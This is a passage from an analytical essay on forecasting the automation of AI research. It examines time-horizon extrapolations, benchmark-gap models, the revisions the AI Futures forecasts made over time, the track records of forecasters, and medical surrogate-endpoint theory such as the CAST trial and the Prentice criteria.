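2. **Choose the horizon a superhuman coder needs.** Lifland's median was 10 years of working time and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.
3. **Choose a doubling time.** Both used 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months.
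4. **Choose a curve.** Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady exponential growth, 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth in which each takes 10% more.
5. **Allow for speed and cost.** Going from a system that matches people to one that is much faster and cheaper added a median of 4 months.
6. **Correct for AI's own help and for secrecy.** AI speeds up research along the way, and companies have better models internally than the public does. The second correction brought the date forward by about 1.2 months.

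A computer then draws values from each range thousands of times and records the arrival dates. Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% interval from late 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027.

With the first four steps set to their medians, the forecast still depends heavily on the assumed growth curve. Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes about 16.3 doublings. These take 73 months with steady exponential growth, 37 months with superexponential growth, and 168 months (14 years) if each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before. The same data and threshold therefore give dates from 2028 to 2039, without accounting for AI speeding up its own development.

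### titotal's critique

One of the blogger titotal's objections to this model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) was that the data didn't justify the superexponential curve. Lifland and Jurkovic's empirical argument for the curve was that METR's doubling time had fallen from 7 months over 2019–2025 to 3.5 months in 2024–2025. They acknowledged that the faster figure came from few data points, which *METR Time Horizons* puts at six. Many curves fit so few points about equally well but diverge widely beyond the data.

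titotal also objected that the forecast barely depends on where it starts. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after that takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within four years from any starting point. Suppose METR had measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at one second instead of 15 minutes. The superexponential curve would still reach 10 years in 42 months, only 5 months later than before. The plain exponential would reach it 44 months later.

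Lifland replies that the chance of superexponential growth shouldn't stay the same when the starting horizon changes so drastically. He thinks the arguments for superexponential growth are stronger at long horizons. For people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks, because the longer tasks need few new skills. In May 2025 he changed the model so that the chance of superexponential growth starts lower and rises with the horizon, which made his median for this method 5 months later. A disclaimer from December 2025 acknowledges that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, but says there isn't enough evidence to do without it.

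This deals with the absurd one-second example but not the underlying problem. Once a simulated trajectory turns superexponential, the forecast date still depends mostly on the assumed curve and very little on what METR measured. The direction of the assumption may be right, since doubling times did get shorter, but the graph can't show how much more they will shrink.

Nguyen and Fithian found an easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which is another reason to be careful with any curve. A trend line through models on both sides of that stretch partly reflects the choice of tasks. Their curve is close to a straight line above 30 minutes, which is somewhat reassuring for extrapolations that start at 16 hours, but few of their tasks are much longer than that.

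### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on a second method, which replaces the single threshold with a list of what a good benchmark score leaves out. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that METR scores automatically, such as making a training program run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far and extended it until it reached 1.5, which is better than about 95% of human attempts, in 2026. They then estimated how many months, at the 2024 rate of progress, it would take to go from that score to a superhuman coder. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates.

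| What remains after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The forecasters roughly agree about longer tasks, the row that METR's trend informs. The other rows add up to about 25 months for Lifland, 17 for Jurkovic and 62 for FutureSearch. Their overall medians for this method were 2028, 2027 and 2032. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the link from the indicator to the outcome, as it was for the two invented forecasters who agreed about METR's graph.

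The evidence for those other rows is thin. For the feedback row, FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores at least 25 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so the agents might struggle without a score to check. Lifland got his range for the same row, 0.8 to 45 months, by multiplying several guesses. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that no existing benchmark could show when most of the milestones have been reached, even though the milestones look measurable. In practice, these rows are small direct forecasts inside a proxy forecast, but splitting the problem up this way shows where people disagree.

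The model turns the months into dates using an assumed pace of AI research that rises as the gaps close. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast. In December 2025 he and Jurkovic reported a bug in how the model calculated this speedup. For a speedup that starts at a factor of 1.1 and ends at 8.5, they had intended a halfway factor of 1.87, but the code used 3.06. The bug made the median about 9 months earlier, a shift roughly as large as many of the real disagreements in the table.

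Lifland had already revised both methods in May 2025. The largest change was to account better for diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement in software takes more research than the last. This added 13 months to the horizon method's forecast and 8 months to the benchmark method's. Together, the changes moved his medians to February 2029 and March 2030.

### How the forecast has moved since

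The AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025. The new model forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecast is based on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The model originally used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 model did, largely because it predicts less help from AI before that point.

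| Published | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: probably 2027 |

Two of the changes in April 2026 show the difference between the path and the link. Kokotajlo and colleagues changed the path by shortening the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 because of new METR data. Kokotajlo also changed the link, cutting the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That removes log₂3, or 1.6, doublings, which at four months each account for about 6 months of a total shift of roughly a year and a half. He made this cut because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which was a reasonable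 thing to update on but means that part of the forecast is not the extrapolation it looks like.

By August the group was less confident in any threshold. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added uplift and revenue as alternative ways to anchor the model. Lifland's 80% interval still ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

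The November revision followed METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

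In response, they kept only the simulated trajectories that matched the new figure. Among those, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

Discarding trajectories that don't fit the evidence is the right way to update a model that is basically correct. But when the evidence falls where even the most aggressive version of the model put less than 4% probability, the model may be wrong, and the few surviving trajectories are then a poor guide. The group looked for explanations and reached no strong conclusions. The new figure is also uncertain, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall factor from 1.3 to 3. If the factor were 1.3 and AI were still responsible for 80% of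 the acceleration, AI alone would contribute a factor of only about 1.24. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not use the time horizon. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, wrote it partly because he thought the AI Futures model was too sensitive to its assumption about how quickly doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. Changing that assumption could move the model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

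It forecasts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = σ(v(log(C × S) − log E)).

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's horizon fit, C is computing power, S is the efficiency of software, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The parameter v sets how fast better AI turns into more automation. A second equation sets how fast software improves:

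growth of S per year = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

L is the number of human researchers. As f rises, people concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, so each remaining task gets L/(1 − f) of labour and research speeds up. The exponents α and ζ set how much research benefits from extra labour and computing power, and β sets how much harder improvements get as software becomes more efficient.

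Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and that computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. He deliberately made several assumptions conservative, such as that AI never reaches 100% of the tasks and that human work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. His median date for 99% automation is "late 2032" in the summary and "mid-2032" further down.

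A rough calculation shows how uncertainty about v affects the forecast. Suppose that f starts at 37.5% and that software and computing power keep growing at their 2026 rates. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. At the low end, f reaches 99% in about three years, and at the high end it takes more than eight. The full model changes these growth rates over time, but Kwa also found that v and β were the two parameters that mattered most.

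Kwa's model drops the time horizon but still has to link effective compute to automation, which it does through the parameters v and E. There is little direct evidence for how much automation a given amount of effective compute produces. Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses and says he spent about 15 hours on the model. He would like to test it on earlier data, but this probably can't be done because there was so little automation before 2025. The model does show that a forecast of the early 2030s doesn't require superexponential growth in time horizons or a fully automated coder. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

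### Is a year-long horizon the same as automated research?

One shortcut is to treat AI research as automated once a model can finish a software or machine-learning project that takes a person a year. Critics object that METR's test tasks are too unlike the rest of AI research. Time horizons for forecasting, writing or graphic design would follow very different curves, and it isn't clear why forecasters should use the software curve to predict when research will be automated.

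Even within one company's research, agents' success rates vary a lot by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve OpenAI's models.

METR has also said that very long horizons are hard to interpret. Most work that takes people months involves other people, but METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a person. METR therefore says there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with no feedback at all.

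Defenders of the indicator value the time horizon because it comes from measurements instead of intuition. They don't usually claim that a long horizon is the same thing as automated research, but they argue that it would be strange if AI beat people at long tasks across a wide enough range of work and research still wasn't automated. That seems right, provided the range is wide. If AI had a long horizon only on checkable software tasks, the obvious explanation would be that choosing projects and judging results are different skills.

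Lifland allowed for some of this. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, measured by how long the best engineers would take. He raised this to 10 years on METR's scale, a factor of 20, because METR's tasks are cleaner and its testers slower. Naam has since put the gap between benchmark and real work at a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. If the gap stays constant, replacing 20 with 41 adds only one doubling, or about four months, to the forecast. But Naam also argues that the gap is growing. If so, no fixed threshold on METR's scale would give the right date.

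## How accurate have forecasts of the indicators been?

Many forecasts of indicators can now be checked against outcomes, but nobody can yet test how well an indicator predicts automated research. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) came closest to a controlled comparison of forecasting methods. They tested six ways of predicting benchmark scores on 38 language models whose scores they already knew.

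### Six methods on the same data

Each method starts from one of two inputs, a model's release date or the computing power that went into training it. The one-step methods use an S-shaped curve to turn the input x directly into a benchmark score y:

y = σ(ax + b).

Here σ is the same function as in METR's horizon fit, and a and b are numbers that make the curve fit the data. The two-step methods first predict a general measure of capability, z, with a straight line, and then turn z into a score:

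z = cx + d, then y = σ(ez + f).

Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures for z. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. The other was the first principal component (PC-1), the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. They left the benchmark they were predicting out of this sum.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), the same kind of curve as in the one-step method, but the extra step lets the forecaster use more data. The first step has to be fitted to frontier models (the best of their time or for their computing power), and there are few of them. The relation between general capability and a benchmark score should be much the same for weak models as for strong ones, so the second step can be fitted to all the models.

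The backtest split the models into four groups by release date. It fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then used the first two groups to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the root mean square error for frontier models across six benchmarks, including competition mathematics and difficult science questions. This is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual scores, so 0.1 means a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

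| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From computing power |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

An intermediate measure helps only when it is well chosen. PC-1 reduced the error of forecasts from both inputs, by about a third for release date. Elo reduced the error by about a quarter for release date but increased it by two-thirds for computing power. The increase probably comes from predicting Elo from computing power, because Elo predicted benchmark scores well when Pimpale and colleagues tested that step alone. Their figures for computing power cover only the first phase of training, while people's preferences between answers probably depend a lot on later phases. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because there were so few frontier models.

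Release date only stands in for everything that has improved over time, including investment, so a forecast based on it could fail badly if investment slowed. Forecasters often have to use it anyway because companies have stopped publishing how much computing power they use. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no figure for 19 of 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026.

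Predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others is easier than forecasting the scores of future models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that predicted new models' remaining scores to within about 4.8 points from five known scores and 2.6 points from ten. This supports the idea that one general capability lies behind many benchmarks, but the method works only for models that already exist.

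All six methods forecast benchmark scores, so the errors in the table don't include any error added by using those scores to predict automated research. Some of the test periods also lasted only two months, while forecasts of automated research usually look years ahead.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then made real forecasts for three benchmarks. They used the second-best method, which predicts Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, because nearly all frontier models have public Elo ratings.

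- **SWE-bench Verified** has 500 problems from real Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of a fault or a missing feature, and has to edit the code until it passes a set of automatic tests.
- **RE-Bench**, METR's set of research engineering tasks, has seven open-ended problems, such as fine-tuning a small language model or making code run faster on a graphics chip. The starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, though higher scores are possible. The median human expert scores 0.66 in eight hours, and an expert at the 90th percentile scores 1.22.
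- **Cybench** has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. The fastest professional team took between two minutes and 25 hours, depending on the task.

Scores on such tests depend heavily on the program that runs the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple program that gave it a few tools and a single attempt, and 62% with the best public program. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for simple and optimised programs, except on RE-Bench, where they had no results for optimised ones.

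A survey by AI Digest, a site that publishes AI explainers, allows a comparison with human judgement. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people forecast the best scores that AI would reach by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, simple set-up | Same, optimised set-up | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
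|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The last column records the best scores anyone reported, so it is a fair test only of the survey and the optimised forecasts. The fitted curve was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Its root mean square error was about 12 points, not much worse than the 9.5 in the backtest, although two benchmarks are a very small sample.

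The survey median had nearly the same errors, 7 points too high and 20 too low. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, a hacking test. Respondents also started from an outdated best score of 35%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) acknowledge in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they supplied this figure, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

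On RE-Bench, the forecast of 0.73 looks far too low against the final score of 1.13, but the comparison is poor. The forecast assumed little effort to get the best out of the model, and the final score covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date fell inside this interval, but the interval spans almost eight years, so this is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

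The survey's most accurate median forecast was for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The median was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but this accuracy came partly from two errors that cancelled out. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement mostly guessed too low, and those who answered afterwards mostly guessed too high.

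### Tournaments and panels

Earlier forecasters did much worse. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity, along with some nearer-term events that organisers could score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that later occurred.

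| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts did better than superforecasters on all four, but still gave the results an average probability of only about 25%. Across all 38 resolved questions, which also cover subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

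This is a good reason to start with the trend, though it gives little support for relying on the trend alone. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. A rule that assumed no change would have forecast AI benchmark scores after 2022 very badly.

The institute's expert panel, LEAP, has made similar errors more recently. In its fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

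The benchmark replaces its problems regularly, so a later set could be harder. The sample is also tiny. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that there were only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so it was off by about three. That is still a large error for a forecast that should have covered a whole year of progress.

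In the eighth wave, panelists forecast METR's time horizon itself. They gave the longest 80% horizon they expected by the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports. (Naam's 4 hours for the same model, used in the previous section, is somewhat higher.)

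A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December implies a doubling time of about seven months. That is slightly slower than METR's trend since 2019 and much slower than its trend since 2024. The median expert therefore either gave little weight to the faster trend or expected it to end. If horizons instead doubled every four months from May, the 80% horizon would reach about 12 hours by the end of the year.

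The panel also forecast when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median forecasts were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings above Mythos Preview's figure, which would take less than six months at the faster pace.

### Ajeya Cotra's revision

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she published her forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest 50% horizon, at just under five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised this to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend was real. She gave a 20% chance to less than 15 hours and a 20% chance to more than about 40.

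In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks left that could challenge the model. Cotra also noted that of the 19 tasks METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she replaced her median forecast of 24 hours with a guess of over 100.

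The new reading accounts for some of this change but probably not all of it. In ten months, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 68 hours if horizons double every four months, and to almost 130 hours if they double every 89 days. Cotra also argued that long tasks may be easier for AI than their length suggests. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide, but a team can split a month-long software project into parts that take days. If AI agents can reliably do two-week tasks, some of them might manage the others and finish much longer projects.

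She doubts this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But if it works for many projects, METR's measure could soon start to rise faster than exponentially, since it is based on how long one person working alone would need.

The revision had little effect on her forecast of the outcome. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. Other forecasters told her that 10% seemed a bit high. After the new reading she thought it was about right again, even though her forecast for the horizon had risen at least fourfold. She explained that research also needs judgement and creativity, and that AI still seemed worse than people at both.

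### Do the errors share a direction?

In most of the errors so far, forecasters expected too little progress. General pessimism about technology doesn't seem to be the cause, since forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air.

One likely cause is that AI records rise in jumps when companies release new models, so forecasters often start from an outdated score and end up too low even if they predict the growth correctly. In the AI Digest survey, the Cybench figure was too old, and o3 changed the FrontierMath score halfway through. Mythos Preview doubled the record during LEAP's eighth wave.

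But some forecasts have been too high. AI 2027 predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were also mostly too high, though her time horizon forecast a year later was too low.

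The grade for a time horizon forecast can depend a lot on which predicted curve is used. AI Futures Project found that METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's original model that reached superhuman coding in March 2027. The horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

People who expect automated research soon seem more likely to overestimate progress on benchmarks, while broad panels seem more likely to underestimate it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* names three staff members who took part in the AI Digest survey. All three ranked in the top 41 of 413. Each had overestimated progress on the benchmark where he did worst, which was SWE-bench Verified for one and RE-Bench for the other two. They did relatively well on Cybench, where the typical forecaster had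 underestimated progress.

Two features of the evidence make underestimates look more common than they are. First, a forecast of a record can be proved too low before its deadline, but it can't be proved too high until the deadline passes. The LEAP forecasts and Cotra's revision were all checked before their deadlines, when only underestimates could be detected. Second, the errors aren't independent. The same few models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, so those three misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

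Correcting every forecast upwards would therefore be a mistake. Raising the survey's forecasts because progress had beaten the median forecast in the 2022 tournament would have improved the Cybench forecast but worsened the SWE-bench one. Wider ranges are easier to justify. Between 70% and 87% of the survey respondents' 80% intervals contained the result, depending on the benchmark. That is quite good for a one-year forecast, but only a minority of respondents chose to give intervals.

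### Does accuracy on indicators carry over to the outcome?

AI Futures Project notes that the median respondent in the AI Digest survey was about right on benchmarks and expected machines to match people at every cognitive task by 2030. Taken naively, the group says, this suggests that the world is on track for machines to do so by then.

Epoch AI compared survey respondents who expected such machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group forecast the benchmarks slightly more accurately, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time if the groups were equally skilled. We therefore can't use one year of benchmark forecasts to judge which group's date is more accurate.

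People who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what the benchmarks mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects progress to take decades. Much of their disagreement is about how good a proxy benchmarks are. The two invented forecasters who agreed about METR's graph would get the same score on the horizon question, even though their forecasts for automated research were very different.

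An indicator helps when people disagree about how it will change. If someone expects automated research to take decades because benchmark progress will soon stall, continued progress is evidence against their view. It is much weaker evidence against the view of someone who expects high scores but thinks research depends on other skills.

The 2022 tournament asked the same people about near-term events and about catastrophes by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between their accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risk. This is only weak evidence about automated research, because the long-term questions were about catastrophes, many of the near-term ones had nothing to do with AI, and the groups differed so little in accuracy that any real relation would have been hard to detect.

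The AI Digest respondents forecast benchmarks accurately but underestimated AI revenue for the same year. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the actual figure. An outdated starting figure explains part of the error, but Epoch AI calculates that typical growth assumptions would have given only about $19 billion even with the correct one.

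Nobody can directly compare people's accuracy on indicators with their accuracy on automated research until more questions about automated research resolve. Even then, people may dispute the answers. Cotra had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she describes deciding that this prediction had been disproved, then finding the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

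## Why can an indicator rise while the outcome does not follow?

Medical researchers worked out much of the theory behind this problem. They often want to know whether a treatment helps people live longer, but finding out can take years, so they measure something that changes sooner, such as tumour size. This measurement, called a surrogate, is the medical equivalent of a proxy indicator.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a famous case of a sensible surrogate failing badly. Some people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats afterward, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to hope that the drugs would save lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 survivors and suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only those 1,727 patients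 entered the main experiment, where they were randomly assigned to receive either a drug or a placebo.

Doctors therefore already knew that the drugs improved the indicator in these patients. But over the next ten months, 4.5% of the patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had a cardiac arrest or died from an irregular heartbeat, compared with 1.2% of those on placebo. The organisers stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, the two drugs had more than doubled the rate of death from any cause, with 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, *Final Report CAST Study*, 1991).

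### Prentice's criteria

A few months before those first results, the statistician Ross Prentice had published a strict definition of a surrogate. For Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, a measurement qualifies only if a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on it is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. He turned this into two conditions that researchers could try to check:

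λ(t | S, W) = λ(t | S) and λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t).

Here λ(t) is the rate at which patients die at time t, W is the treatment, and S is the record of the surrogate up to time t. The first condition means that once doctors know S, they can't predict the risk of death any better by also knowing the treatment. The second means that knowing S helps them predict that risk.

Healthcare Economist's *Surrogate outcomes and the Prentice criteria* (2019) gives a longer version with four conditions. With Y for the outcome and f(Y | W) for the distribution of Y given the treatment, they are:

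1. f(Y | W) ≠ f(Y): the treatment affects the outcome.
2. f(S | W) ≠ f(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
3. f(Y | S) ≠ f(Y): the surrogate carries information about the outcome.
4. f(Y | S, W) = f(Y | S): given the surrogate, the treatment carries no further information about the outcome.

The heart drugs met the first three conditions but not the fourth. If fewer extra beats meant a lower risk, and the drugs affected survival only by reducing those beats, deaths would have fallen. Deaths rose instead, so the drugs must have affected survival in some other way.

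Molenberghs (2002) notes that the criteria are hard to verify in practice. They match Prentice's definition exactly only when the surrogate and the outcome are both yes-or-no events. Prentice also stressed that a surrogate works only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol.

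In AI, the "treatment" is whatever a company did to raise the indicator. Suppose two companies both reach a time horizon of 167 hours, one by training a much more capable general model and the other by training heavily on software tasks that resemble METR's. Under the fourth condition, both companies would be equally close to automating research, which seems very unlikely. The link between the horizon and automated research therefore depends on how companies lengthen the horizon, and their methods may change.

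### Why correlation is not enough

Extra heartbeats predicted death in patients who took no drugs, possibly because a damaged heart causes both the extra beats and the sudden deaths. The damage would then be a confounder, something that affects the surrogate and the outcome separately. Suppressing the beats would leave the damage in place, and any harmful side effect of the drug would add to the risk of death.

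A treatment can improve a surrogate that correlates positively with the outcome and still make the outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change to an online service that might increase short-term use but reduce the number of people who stay with the service.

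Confounding is a serious problem for AI indicators because many of them rise together. Time horizons, benchmark scores, computing power and spending have all grown for years, so any of them would correlate strongly with any measure of research progress that also grew. We can't infer from that correlation whether longer time horizons speed up research or whether more spending raises both.

A forecaster can use a correlation without knowing its cause, as long as the process behind it stays the same. Doctors, for example, could still use extra heartbeats to identify untreated patients at high risk. But the correlation can stop holding when someone acts on the indicator directly, as the doctors did with their drugs and as AI companies do when they train a model to score well.

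### The surrogate index

One response is to combine several short-term surrogates into a single prediction of the long-term outcome, as *The Surrogate Index* does (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025). This method needs data from an experiment, recording the surrogates and who received the treatment. It also needs data from other people, often in the past, recording the surrogates and the final outcome.

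The second set gives the index, which is the average outcome for people with surrogate values s and background characteristics x:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

Researchers then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. They estimate the effect on the outcome by subtracting the untreated group's average index from the treated group's.

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra point in maths goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 1 percentage point higher. The estimated effect of smaller classes on graduation is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1, or 4 percentage points, and nobody has to decide by intuition whether maths or reading matters more.

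Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California that had followed people for nine years. They set aside the long-term results for one of its four locations and used the other three to build the index. With employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters, they came close to the nine-year effect on employment. But the method depends on three assumptions, all of which cause problems for forecasts of fully automated AI research.

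| Assumption | What it requires | Problem for full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Treated and untreated groups are alike, after adjusting for known differences | There is no untreated group of leading AI companies |
| Surrogacy | Prentice's condition: given the surrogates, the treatment says nothing more about the outcome | Nobody can check this before seeing the outcome |
| Comparability | The surrogates imply the same outcome in both sets of data | There is no second set |

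The missing second set is the most basic of these problems. Nobody has seen full automation, so there are no records to estimate μ from. A forecaster who gives automation a 70% chance at a horizon above 2,000 hours is choosing a value of μ by judgement. Data on partial automation would help, but comparability also requires the older data to cover the surrogate values in the new data. No AI company has yet worked with a model whose measured horizon is anywhere near 2,000 hours, so the forecaster has to extrapolate.

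Athey and colleagues suggest building a "library" of indices that have worked across many similar programmes. This suits job training, which governments try repeatedly. But AI research may be fully automated only once, and an index can't be checked against that outcome until the forecast is no longer needed.

### Tasks that are easy to grade

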